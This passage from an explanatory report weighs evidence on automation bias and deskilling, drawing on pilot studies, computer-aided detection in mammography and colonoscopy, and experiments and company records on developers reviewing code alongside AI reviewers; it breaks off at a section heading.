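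Aviation also makes practice compulsory. Under the regulations Casner and colleagues describe, pilots who haven't flown for six months can't fly under instrument rules, and airlines require their pilots to do recurrent training. Code reviewers have no comparable requirement, so a developer may go a year without reviewing anything unaided, and nobody would know whether they still could.

The skills that faded most among the pilots are also closer to code review than hand-flying is. A reviewer has to keep track of what a program is doing, recognise that something is wrong and work out why. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026) cites research that builds on the pilot studies to warn that developers who use AI may lose cognitive skills without noticing. That is still an argument by analogy. None of the 16 pilots ever practised navigating by beacon alone, whereas developers who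 write and debug code by hand still practise much of what review requires. They lose that practice if they leave the writing and debugging to agents as well.

Bainbridge suggested that operators preserve their skill by controlling the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. A software team could similarly have people review some pull requests before they see the AI's comments. Senior developers would probably need to do this too, because in the studies of pilots, long experience did not make up for a lack of recent practice.

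## What has medicine found with computer-aided detection switched on, and then off?

Looking for cancer on X-rays or through a colonoscope is closer to code review than flying is, because doctors search mostly healthy tissue for rare faults. Since the late 1990s, many of these doctors have worked with a computer that marks suspicious places. Researchers have long measured what the doctors miss with the computer on, and more recently have also measured what they miss with it off.

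### How computer-aided detection marks a mammogram

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast. In computer-aided detection (CAD), software places marks, called prompts, on areas of the mammogram that might contain a tumour. The reader, usually a radiologist, is supposed to study the images before looking at the prompts, and then decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. Older CAD systems only pointed to features, leaving the reader to judge whether they were cancer.

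One widely studied system, R2 ImageChecker, marked around 90% of cancers in an early evaluation but averaged about two prompts per case. Routine screening finds roughly five cancers per 1,000 women, so a reader would have to dismiss hundreds of false prompts for every cancer.

CAD can miss a cancer by placing no prompts, or by placing them only on other parts of the image. An AI reviewer can fail in the same two ways. It may post nothing about the invoice function, or post three comments about variable names and none about the missing header. The colleague might find the second failure harder to notice, because the AI appears to have read the code closely.

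### Cancers that the aid failed to mark

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, tested how readers cope when CAD misses a cancer. An earlier British trial of ImageChecker had included only about 16 such cancers, too few for their analysis, so they chose 60 cases in which CAD had missed 20 of the 30 cancers. Twenty readers from the earlier trial looked at these cases with CAD's output. On average they recalled only 52% of the cancers, and they did especially badly on those CAD had missed.

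To check whether those cancers were simply hard to see, the researchers showed the same cases to 19 other readers without CAD. They caught significantly more cancers, and the gap was widest for the ones CAD had failed to mark. A software team needs the same comparison for the bugs its AI reviewer misses.

The researchers could not randomly assign readers to the two groups because they thought of the second study only after seeing the results of the first. The readers with CAD also had some reason to trust it, since it had missed about three in ten cancers in the earlier trial and the researchers deliberately hid that it now missed two in three. So the readers may have relied on CAD about as much as their experience justified. A software team could have the same problem if its AI reviewer performs well on most of the code but much worse on an unfamiliar part.

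Later experiments had similar results. *The message matters* summarises several in which, compared with working without CAD, people missed fewer cancers when it marked them correctly and more when it failed. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* suggests that a CAD mark draws people's search toward the marked area and away from the rest of the image. In one experiment, people were also more likely to find a cancer and then dismiss it as benign when CAD had marked the wrong place.

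If prompts influence where people look, people might do better to search before seeing them. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, participants who examined each image before seeing CAD's prompts missed fewer cancers overall than those who saw the prompts from the start, with no more false alarms. However, they missed more of the cancers that CAD had marked correctly, 11% compared with 6%. Other researchers had worried that people would search carelessly if they knew CAD might catch what they missed. The result is only partial evidence against that worry, because both groups expected CAD's help. The comparison therefore can't show whether the initial search was as careful as it would have been without CAD.

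Even skilled readers can do worse with computer-aided detection (CAD). Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, found that CAD helped readers who were worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue and hindered those who were better at it. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues tested radiologists at every level of experience with an AI that sometimes gave wrong suggestions, which impaired their readings, according to Inside Precision Medicine. A software team should therefore measure its best reviewers too.

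### What happened in routine screening

The large American comparisons of computer-aided detection (CAD) used ordinary screening, whereas laboratory studies include far more cancers, and often far more CAD errors, than occur in a clinic. US regulators approved CAD for mammography in 1998, and by 2008 radiologists were using it on 74% of mammograms, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*. That review describes a 2007 comparison by Fenton and colleagues, which found that radiologists were less accurate overall with CAD. A further study in 2011 found that CAD led radiologists to recall more women without catching a larger share of cancers.

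In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, Lehman, Wellman and Buist (2015) reached a similar conclusion with newer equipment. CAD did not improve any measure of accuracy across more than 625,000 digital mammograms read by 271 radiologists at 66 facilities, according to Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute's *Computer-aided detection does not improve breast cancer screening* (2015).

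This doesn't prove that radiologists became complacent. CAD may have pointed out few cancers that they would otherwise have missed, or they may have dismissed its correct prompts among all the false ones. CAD may also have found extra cancers while the radiologists found fewer themselves, so the two effects cancelled out. The total can't distinguish between these explanations, and a software team's overall catch rate has the same limitation.

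Modern AI has done much better. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women in Sweden's screening programme to either AI-supported reading or the standard reading by two people. Readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and their reading workload was 44% lower.

The trial also counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings and are medicine's closest equivalent to escaped defects. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, so the extra detections were not accompanied by more missed cancers. Screening with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and cleared the same share of healthy women.

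Patients got better detection with less human reading, which is a strong example of people sensibly shifting their effort. But the trial measured radiologists and AI together, so it doesn't show how many of the AI's missed cancers the radiologists would catch, or how well they would read if the AI were unavailable.

Sánchez found only smaller or non-randomised studies on that question. Readers in these studies became much less accurate when the AI gave a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer, and physicians trained in AI literacy still followed wrong advice. Sánchez concludes that such studies don't establish how large the harm is or how long it lasts.

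People can also fail to use good advice. In the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis in the review, physicians with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, although the model alone scored 92%. Code review involves open-ended reasoning as well as spotting faults, so software teams may find that reviewers both rely too much on AI and fail to use its good advice.

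### Colonoscopy on days without the AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist guides a camera through the large bowel and inspects its lining on the way out. The endoscopist mainly looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer and can usually be removed on the spot. An AI system can analyze the live video and draw a box around anything that looks like a polyp, a broader category that includes adenomas.

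Clinics judge endoscopists by their adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* (Spadaccini, Menini and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 136 gastroenterologists whose rates ranged from 7.4% to 52.5%. Each extra percentage point was associated with about a 3% lower risk of later cancer for their patients. Across 44 randomised trials, AI raised the average rate from 36.7% to 44.7%, though most of the gain came from small growths that rarely become cancer.

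*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines how endoscopists perform without AI once they are used to working with it. Four Polish centres introduced the AI in late 2021 as part of a trial in which it was on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with those from AI-off days in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 procedures at each centre after the introduction, to give people time to get used to the AI. All 19 endoscopists were experienced, averaging almost 28 years in practice.

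Before they began using AI, the endoscopists found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. After they began using it, they found one in 22.4% of 648 colonoscopies done with the AI off, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After the researchers adjusted for patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been (interval 0.53 to 0.89).

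The endoscopists could see whether the AI was running, so on AI-off days they had no reason to leave any of the search to it. Calibrated reliance therefore can't explain a drop on those days. If the AI caused the drop, it did so by changing their habits or their ability.

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that endoscopists became less motivated and focused. They cite an eye-tracking experiment in which people moved their eyes less over the video when the AI was on, and a mammography experiment in which readers detected fewer cancers when they expected a computer's support. Both experiments found changes while people were using AI or expecting its help, so they make it plausible that the habit continues after the AI is switched off, but they don't demonstrate it.

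With the AI on, the endoscopists found an adenoma in 25.3% of colonoscopies, which was no better than their old unaided rate. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have exaggerated the AI's benefit, because regular exposure had already made the endoscopists in the comparison group worse. But something unrelated to the AI could also have reduced detection, whether the AI was on or off.

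### What critics said about the Polish study

A heavier workload is one possible explanation. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. Busier or more tired endoscopists might find less. However, the number rose mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres see more patients from their waiting lists. The study counted only diagnostic procedures, so total workload may have risen much less than the number of colonoscopies in the study. The suspension could still have changed which patients came in.

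In the later period, more of the patients were men, which should have raised the detection rate, and the median age was 59 instead of 62, which should have lowered it. Adjusting for the recorded differences barely changed the odds ratio, from 0.70 to 0.69. But the adjustment grouped ages only as under 60 or 60 and over, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of the patients. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks some distortion probably remains, and found it unclear whether all the later patients were randomly assigned to AI-off days.

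Zhou's other main criticism is that the researchers had no record of withdrawal time, the time an endoscopist spends inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the scope. A reminder to slow down might have fixed the problem if endoscopists had begun to hurry. Lost ability would be a more likely explanation if they took as long as before and still found less. Osmani doubted that people with decades of experience could lose real skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead.

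The study's secondary results are weaker evidence against skill loss than other critics suggested. According to Margondai and colleagues, Ahmad (2025) argued that skill loss was hard to reconcile with the lack of a significant decline in adenomas per colonoscopy or in the detection of advanced adenomas. But the average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportion as the main result, and the drop just missed statistical significance. Advanced adenomas held steady at about 0.06 per colonoscopy, but they were so rare that the data can't rule out a fall of almost half.

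The centres with the highest initial detection rates saw the largest drops. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. That could explain the pattern, but it is a less natural explanation for why detection rates fell at all four centres.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, offered a more favourable interpretation called skill reallocation. When an AI reliably spots polyps, endoscopists may give less attention to spotting them and more to exposing the whole lining or deciding what to do about a growth. The study was not designed to test whether endoscopists got better at these other tasks, and it contains no evidence that they did. Even if they did improve, they still found fewer adenomas when working without the AI. The letter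 recommends that hospitals track performance with and without the AI separately and schedule regular practice with it switched off, which is sensible under either interpretation.

In the same exchange of letters, Levartovsky and Kopylov suggested that the study may have understated the problem because it left out serrated lesions, flat growths that are harder to spot than ordinary adenomas. The study team agreed that the effect might be larger for these lesions and described their work as hypothesis-generating.

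### Taking the AI away in Norway

Norwegian researchers used a design that can test whether using computer-aided detection leaves doctors worse at working without it. Each doctor works without the aid, then with it, and then without it again. Comparing the first two phases shows what the aid adds, while comparing the first and last shows whether using it changed the doctor's unaided performance. Differences between doctors matter less because each doctor is compared with their own earlier work.

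Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies at three clinics between 2021 and 2025. Before the trial, six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The outcome was the share of colonoscopies in which they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

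| Endoscopists | Before the AI | AI on | After removal | Odds ratio, after removal compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

The less experienced group did better while the AI was on. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting level. Individual results varied a good deal, with three of the experienced endoscopists finding less than before and three finding more.

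The result for the less experienced group is hard to interpret and could hide a real loss of skill. Three of the group's seven members did only 56 colonoscopies between them in the last phase. These three found fewer polyps than most of the others, so their near-absence raised the group's raw average. This is why the average rose from 31.9% to 36.3% while the odds ratio is close to 1. Patients in the last phase were also older, and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease. Both differences make a polyp more likely, and the odds ratio does not adjust for them. The average colonoscopy in the last phase also took place 17 months later than the average one in the first, and people who are still learning would normally improve over that time.

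The experienced group gives a cleaner test, since its patients changed less and its members had less to learn. But the AI didn't help these endoscopists even while it was on. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been averse to using it, and some found its sound signal disturbing. If they largely ignored the AI, they had little chance to come to depend on it. The same could happen in a software team, so a trial there should also record how often reviewers act on the AI's comments.

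### How the two studies fit together

Yuichi Mori is an author of both studies, so the different results do not come from rival groups. The studies differ in several ways that could explain the results.

| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Looked back at records from before and after the AI arrived | Followed the same endoscopists through three planned phases |
| Unaided colonoscopies | 795 before, 648 after | 1,753 before, 1,521 after |
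| Exposure at the later test | AI still in use on other days | AI removed |
| Outcome | At least one adenoma or cancer of any size | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more, by the endoscopist's estimate |
| Inflammatory bowel disease | Excluded | Included |
| Odds ratio for experienced endoscopists | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

Pedersen and colleagues emphasise the difference in exposure to the AI. The Polish endoscopists were still using it on other days, so any habit of waiting for its boxes would have been recent. In Norway, such a habit could have faded after the AI was removed. The average colonoscopy after removal took place about four months later than the average one with the AI on, so a dip in detection in the first few weeks might not show in the phase's overall result.

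A Japanese study complicates this explanation. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection (2025)*, Okumura and colleagues followed one centre for three years. The AI was installed in half of its examination rooms, and endoscopists worked both with and without it during the same period, as in Poland. Their unaided detection rate did not decline, and those who had started with high rates continued to improve. General improvement over the three years could have masked some loss, but the study is evidence against the idea that working alongside the AI always makes unaided performance worse.

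The choice of outcome may matter as much as exposure. The Polish study counted adenomas of any size, while the Norwegian trial ignored polyps under 5 millimetres. Both results could be correct if the Polish endoscopists had mainly stopped noticing tiny growths. The number of advanced adenomas found in Poland stayed steady, which fits this explanation, but there were too few to confirm it.

The two results are also closer together than "significant" and "not significant" suggest. Both confidence intervals include odds ratios from 0.76 to 0.89. From the Polish rate of 28.4%, odds ratios in that range would mean a drop to between 23% and 26%. A simple test of the difference between the two odds ratios gives a p-value of about 0.07, so chance could account for the gap.

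The Norwegian trial makes it unlikely that its experienced endoscopists suffered a lasting loss as large as the Polish drop. They could still have suffered a smaller loss, or a temporary one while they used the AI regularly. Neither study demonstrates deskilling in the strict sense, because neither tested whether endoscopists could still find the missing adenomas by trying harder. The evidence for such deskilling is stronger in pilots, who struggled with navigation and diagnosis even though they knew they were being tested.

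A better study would combine the two designs. It would measure unaided performance before the AI is introduced, on randomly chosen AI-off days while it is in use, and after it is removed. If performance dropped on the AI-off days but recovered after the AI was removed, that would suggest a temporary habit, whereas a drop that persisted would suggest lost skill. The study would also need a comparison group that never used the AI, to separate its effects from those of time and experience. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which people work both with and without the AI, in random order.

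### An outcome recorded for every procedure

Both studies were possible because endoscopists record what they find in every colonoscopy, whether or not anyone is studying them, and a laboratory confirms any adenomas. Researchers could therefore calculate a baseline from the months before the AI was introduced.

Code review has no such record. The closest equivalent would be the share of pull requests in which the human reviewer finds at least one real bug. Review logs contain comments, but nobody routinely checks which of them identify real bugs. A team could have people or a language model classify old comments to reconstruct an approximate baseline.

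Even then, the rate would be harder to interpret than it is in medicine. AI in the examination room doesn't change how many adenomas patients arrive with, but an AI reviewer leaves fewer bugs for people to find once the author has fixed the ones it reports. Using AI to write the code also changes the number of bugs. The rate could therefore fall without reviewers becoming less vigilant.

Researchers have also linked the adenoma detection rate to later cancers, while a count of review comments has no comparable link to later failures. But the detection rate has limits too. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy (2026)*, a letter about the Japanese study, points out that endoscopists found larger adenomas and invasive cancers more often without the AI, with invasive cancers found at more than twice the rate. It suggests that the AI may distract endoscopists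 with trivial growths. The study didn't assign patients at random, so the groups may have differed. Still, a high count of small bugs could mislead a software team in the same way.

Sample size is another obstacle. Pedersen and colleagues planned for 688 colonoscopies per phase in each group to detect a rise from 30% to 35% with 80% power. The usual formula for comparing two groups gives twice as many, 1,376. A software team that merges 50 pull requests a week would need six months per phase to reach that number.

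A decline in vigilance is even harder to detect because bugs are rare. Suppose that 10 of every 100 pull requests contain a bug and a reviewer's catch rate falls from 50% to 40%. The share of all pull requests in which the reviewer finds a bug then falls only from 5% to 4%, and detecting this would take about 6,700 pull requests per phase. If the team knew in advance which pull requests contained a bug, it could detect the same decline with about 390 of those per phase.

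## What happens when developers review code with an AI review in front of them?

Researchers can plant bugs in code and count how many of them reviewers find. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues did this with and without an AI review in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024). In October 2026, Yang and colleagues still cited that experiment as controlled evidence against trusting AI reviews too much.

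### The experiment with GPT-4's reviews

The researchers prepared six small programs, including a stopwatch and a game of tic-tac-toe, in both Java and Python. They planted 48 issues across the 12 versions, avoiding very obvious ones such as bugs that crash the program. Only 14 were bugs in how the program works. The rest, such as duplicated code or documentation that didn't match the code, made the program harder to maintain.

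Twenty-nine developers, with an average of 11 years' programming experience, contributed 72 reviews, 24 in each of three conditions. In one condition, they had no AI review. In another, they started from a review by GPT-4, which had received the program and a one-sentence request for a detailed review. In the third, they started from a review that listed every planted issue. The researchers wrote this review themselves and asked ChatGPT to rephrase it, but told the developers that it was generated automatically.

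Developers could delete or reword the comments they received and add their own. Each developer reviewed up to three programs, each under a different condition. The researchers selected the 72 reviews so that every condition covered the same programs equally often.

| | No AI review | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average issues in the review the developer received | none | 8.8 | 4.0 |
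| Average number of those that the developer kept | none | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Average issues in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Distinct lines commented on, across all reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Median share of planted issues in the final review | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Average time in minutes | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Average confidence, out of 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Developers reported more issues with GPT-4's help, but they did not find a larger share of the planted ones. Two outside developers rated the severity of the issues from 1 to 3. The planted issues averaged 2.2, compared with 1.8 for the other issues that unaided reviewers found and 1.6 for the others that GPT-4 raised. GPT-4 therefore made the reviews longer mostly by adding minor points. It also missed some serious bugs, including one that made a program use base 8 instead of base 16 when converting numbers to hexadecimal.

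The AI reviews did not save time either. Developers took longer on average with one, though not significantly so in statistical terms. Tufano and colleagues think reading and checking the comments used up any time the AI might have saved. In the more recent survey by Newman and colleagues, developers who used AI for review found it no easier to keep up with the volume of pull requests. Reviewers' confidence in the Tufano study didn't change significantly, so asking them how sure they felt would not have revealed any difference in how they worked.

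### What reviewers added themselves

On average, developers kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 raised. This doesn't show automation bias, because most of those issues may have been real. The researchers didn't plant any false ones, so the experiment couldn't measure how often developers would have accepted them.

The number of issues developers added themselves is a better sign of a change in behaviour. Without an AI review, they reported 7.7 issues on average. With GPT-4's review, they kept 7.1 of its issues and added about 4.7 of their own. Some of this drop is sensible, since developers don't need to write a comment that the AI has already written.

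The difference in the number of lines they commented on is harder to explain this way. Developers without an AI review commented on 484 distinct lines in total, compared with 371 for those who had GPT-4's review. The second figure includes the lines GPT-4 had flagged. It is almost a quarter lower, but it should have been the same or higher if developers had kept GPT-4's comments and also made all the comments they would have made without it.

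Each developer commented on about as many lines with an AI review as without one, but the lines that different developers commented on overlapped more. In one program, three unaided reviewers found eight issues in places that only one of them commented on, while three reviewers with GPT-4's review found three. A second reviewer may therefore add less if both reviewers start from the same AI review.

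These counts are noisy because a single comment can cover many lines. They also show only where developers commented, and a developer may have read other lines carefully without commenting on them.

Developers still reviewed the code themselves when they had an AI review. Those who received the complete review had no way of knowing that it was complete, and they kept looking for issues in their first session with it. They added between five and six of their own on average, even though the review already contained every issue the researchers had planted.

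### How many of GPT-4's misses did reviewers find?

Tufano and colleagues don't report how often developers caught issues that the AI review missed, but their results allow a rough estimate. GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted issues on average, which left 58% for the developers to find. The final reviews contained a median of 50%, so developers seem to have added about 8 percentage points, or 14% of what GPT-4 missed. Unaided developers found a median of 50% of all the planted issues.

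The gap between 14% and 50% may not mean that developers left most of the search to the AI. The 14% estimate subtracts a mean from a median, and these can differ a lot when each program contains only one to seven planted issues. It also assumes that developers kept every planted issue GPT-4 had found. If they kept only 89% of them, they started with 37% of all planted issues and found another 13 percentage points themselves, which would be 22% of the issues GPT-4 missed.

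The 50% may also be the wrong comparison, because the issues GPT-4 missed may have been harder to find. In the extreme case, unaided developers found every issue that GPT-4 would have found. They would then have needed to find only 14% of the others to reach 50% overall, and the AI review would have done no harm.

A more realistic comparison uses the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, where people had caught 55% of the bugs that the best AI reviewer found and 36% of those it missed. If the same ratio applied here, unaided developers would have found about 41% of the issues that GPT-4 missed, which is still well above 14% or 22%. The ratio is only a guide because it comes from a much newer model and from real bugs. Tufano and colleagues published their data, so it may be possible to count directly how often unaided developers found the issues that GPT-4 missed.

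Chance could also explain the whole gap. The researchers used a regression to estimate how GPT-4's review affected the odds of finding a planted issue, adjusting for the program, the type of issue and the developer's experience. The coefficient, a log odds ratio, was −0.004, with a standard error of 0.351. The best estimate is therefore that the AI review made almost no difference to the total number of planted issues found, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about half the odds to about double.

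Starting from a catch rate of 50%, that range corresponds to a total between 33% and 66%. At 66%, developers would have found about 42% of GPT-4's misses, which is what we would expect from unaided reviewers based on the benchmark. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the regression doesn't account for the same developer looking for several issues. Tufano and colleagues also warn that their study may have been too small.

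### One session with an older model

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and in this experiment it received only the program's text. Today's AI reviewers are better, so they leave fewer bugs for people to catch, but they also give people more reason to trust them. The experiment doesn't show whether people using today's AI reviewers would catch the bugs that remain.

The experiment also can't show whether people become less vigilant over time, because each developer saw GPT-4's review of only one program. In the flight simulations, complacency appeared only after the first ten minutes. Developers who have seen an AI reviewer be right for a year might check it less than the participants did. But they might also have learned what it tends to miss, and check those things more.

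### Distraction or reminder?

An AI review could narrow a developer's search in two ways. Its comments might draw attention to particular lines, as a colleague's comments could, or the developer might assume that the AI has already checked everything else. Spadini, Calikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, studied the first of these without AI. They asked 85 developers to review one of two code changes, each containing three planted bugs. About half could see an earlier reviewer's comment pointing out one of the bugs.

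In one change, the comment was about a function that would crash if it received an empty value, which reviewers often don't check for. Of the 21 developers who saw the comment, 13 found a second bug of the same kind, compared with 2 of the 17 who didn't see it. In the other change, the comment was about an unusual case that the program handled wrongly. Seeing that comment made no significant difference to whether developers found a similar bug, probably because they were already looking for such cases.

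Spadini and colleagues conclude that comments are useful reminders and don't distract people from other bugs. The claim that they are useful reminders has strong support. An AI comment about the missing header in the invoice function could likewise prompt a colleague to look for the same problem elsewhere.

The evidence on distraction is weaker. In the first change, 14 of the 21 developers who saw the comment found the unrelated bug, compared with 14 of the 17 who didn't. In the second change, the figures were 13 of 22 and 16 of 25. Neither difference was statistically significant, but both point towards some distraction, and the groups were too small to rule out a large effect. An AI review with nine comments might also distract people more than a single comment does.

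### Agreeing with the AI's verdict

Some AI reviewers, including Copilot, also give a verdict on the whole pull request. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues tested how the way a verdict is presented affects people's decisions. They recruited 34 people with programming experience, about half of them working developers. Each participant reviewed nine small changes from an open-source project, deciding whether to accept each one after seeing a recommendation from GPT-4o.

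| What participants saw | Decisions that matched the AI's | Average trust, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 67% | 3.41 |
| Verdict and review comments | 89% | 3.77 |
| Verdict, comments and explanations linked to the code | 77% | 3.99 |

Participants agreed with the AI significantly more often when its verdict came with comments than when it came alone. They reported the most trust when they also had explanations linked to particular lines, but they agreed with the AI less often than when they had comments without explanations. This difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A fault in how the study assigned code changes to conditions could also have contributed to the differences.

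Gao and colleagues suggest that detailed explanations give people more to object to. Every participant who expressed doubt about the AI's reasoning did so after seeing the detailed explanations. If this is right, people may check a short, plausible review less than one that shows its evidence, and their survey answers about trust could suggest the opposite of what they do.

However, this experiment can't show whether anyone relied on the AI too much. Every recommendation matched the project's real decision, so people who followed the AI were always right by the study's standard. The experiment also had no condition without a recommendation, so it can't show how often participants would have reached the same decision alone. Gao and colleagues propose a further experiment with some flawed recommendations.

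Participants also had to write a reason for each decision, because some people in a pilot study had finished so quickly that they had probably reviewed the code superficially. Writing reasons may have made participants more careful than reviewers who can approve a change with one click.

### Reviewers at work

Two studies took place inside companies and used real code. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues asked ten developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar to review two pull requests each. In one review, an AI assistant started with a summary and a list of possible problems, while in the other it only answered questions. The researchers designed the question-only version partly because Tufano and colleagues had found that an AI review can steer people towards certain lines of code.

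Most developers preferred to have the AI's review at the start, especially for large pull requests or unfamiliar code. This could be risky, because AI reviewers are less likely to catch bugs in large changes, and a person who doesn't know the code is less able to notice what the AI has missed. One developer worried about concentrating on the AI's suggestions and said, "maybe I could miss something else". Another thought the tool would help most with colleagues who usually skim a change and approve it. Those colleagues wouldn't be reviewing carefully anyway, so even an imperfect AI review could improve the result.

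The study collected opinions and observations but did not count how many bugs developers caught. It therefore shows that some reviewers recognise the risk, but not whether they missed any bugs.

*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a much larger randomised trial at Meta. When a human reviewer commented on a problem, an AI wrote a patch to fix it. In the first trial, in late 2024, both the code's author and the reviewer could see the patch. Changes spent 5.5% longer in review than those without AI patches. Reviewers also spent more time looking at each change (6.7% more in the paper's table, 5.5% more in its text).

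Engineers said they felt they had to check the patches before accepting a change. In a second trial, Meta hid the patches from reviewers unless they chose to open them, and there was no longer a significant slowdown. The reviewers evidently did not accept the AI's work without checking it. But the patches addressed problems the reviewers had found themselves, so the trial doesn't show how hard people search for problems an AI reviewer has missed. It also measured time, not the number of bugs caught.

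### When people know that AI wrote the code

Other experiments have tested how people respond to AI as an author. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, analysed responses from 79 students and 14 professionals. For each of four real security flaws, participants chose between two patches, both written by AI models. The researchers then falsely told them that a person had written one patch and an AI the other, and let them change their choice.

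Participants abandoned the patch they had chosen 17% of the time when they were told that an AI had written it, and 6% of the time when they were told that a person had. The students accounted for this difference. Professionals switched in 2 of 28 cases under either label, but there were too few of them to rule out a bias. In 73% of their explanations, participants didn't mention who had written the patch.

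This looks like the opposite of automation bias, but the experiment didn't test whether people find faults. The researchers had checked that every patch fixed its flaw, so a participant could switch for a bad reason and still end up with a working patch. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) comes closer to ordinary review. Its researchers planted faults in four short Python files, labelled some sections as the work of a fictional AI tool, and tracked people's eyes as they reviewed the files. People gave the labelled code the same scrutiny as the rest but spent more time on it.

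In October 2026, Rahman and colleagues were still calling for controlled studies of automation bias, fatigue and skill among people who review AI-written pull requests. Even if such studies confirm that people are wary of AI-written code, those people could still rely too much on an AI reviewer to find bugs.

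## What do the records of real teams show about how closely people review?

Most code-review experiments last a session or two, while review logs cover months or years of ordinary work. A log usually records the time of each review, the reviewer's verdict and any comments. It doesn't show how carefully the reviewer read the code or how many bugs there were to find, so studies of logs have to measure vigilance indirectly.

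### Review at a company whose output tripled

The most detailed record comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, developers were opening 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and about 90% of them carried the company's label for AI-written changes. The number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so the load per reviewer doubled.

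Over the study period, the share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Throughout the period, human reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without writing anything.

These percentages suggest people were reviewing much less closely, but they don't account for the growth in the number of pull requests. The table converts them into counts, assuming the starting percentages applied in early 2025. There were about 310 pull requests in April 2026 for every 100 in early 2025. The percentages are rounded, so the later counts don't add up exactly.

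| What happened | Out of 100 in early 2025 | Out of 310 in April 2026 | Change per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human reviewer commented | 39 | 65 | 1.1 times as many |
| A human reviewer approved silently | 50 | 155 | 2.1 times as many |
| No human reviewed it | 11 | 99 | |

People commented on more pull requests in total than before, but each reviewer commented on about as many as before. When He and colleagues counted directly, they also found that the median reviewer left comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled.

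A reviewer who had time for only about three thorough reviews a month would produce this pattern when the queue doubled, even without trusting the AI. A reviewer who had started to leave most of the checking to the AI could also produce it. People may also have had less to say because authors had fixed the problems the AI found before a colleague looked. Silence alone is not a sign of reliance on AI, since people were already approving half of all pull requests silently when few had an AI review.

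Human review fell partly because the company, late in the period, began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. That may have been unwise, but it isn't evidence about the vigilance of reviewers, who never saw those changes. A team that does the same should leave these pull requests out when it measures how closely its people review.

Some of the company's other figures suggest closer review. After the mandate, AI-written pull requests drew about 9% more human comments than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. They also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging. The average number of comments on a developer's pull requests rose after the mandate, even though a smaller share of pull requests received any. Reviewers may have concentrated their comments on fewer changes, which would be sensible if they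 chose the riskiest ones, but the study didn't measure risk.

The company's records can't isolate the effect of AI review, because it spread to nearly everyone at once. After June 2025, 82% of pull requests received an AI review, whether or not the author was using AI that month. He and colleagues therefore describe the trends in review without estimating what caused them. They also looked for signs of harm after merging and found no rise in the share of changes that developers had to revert.

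### Do rising approvals show that reviewers have stopped looking?

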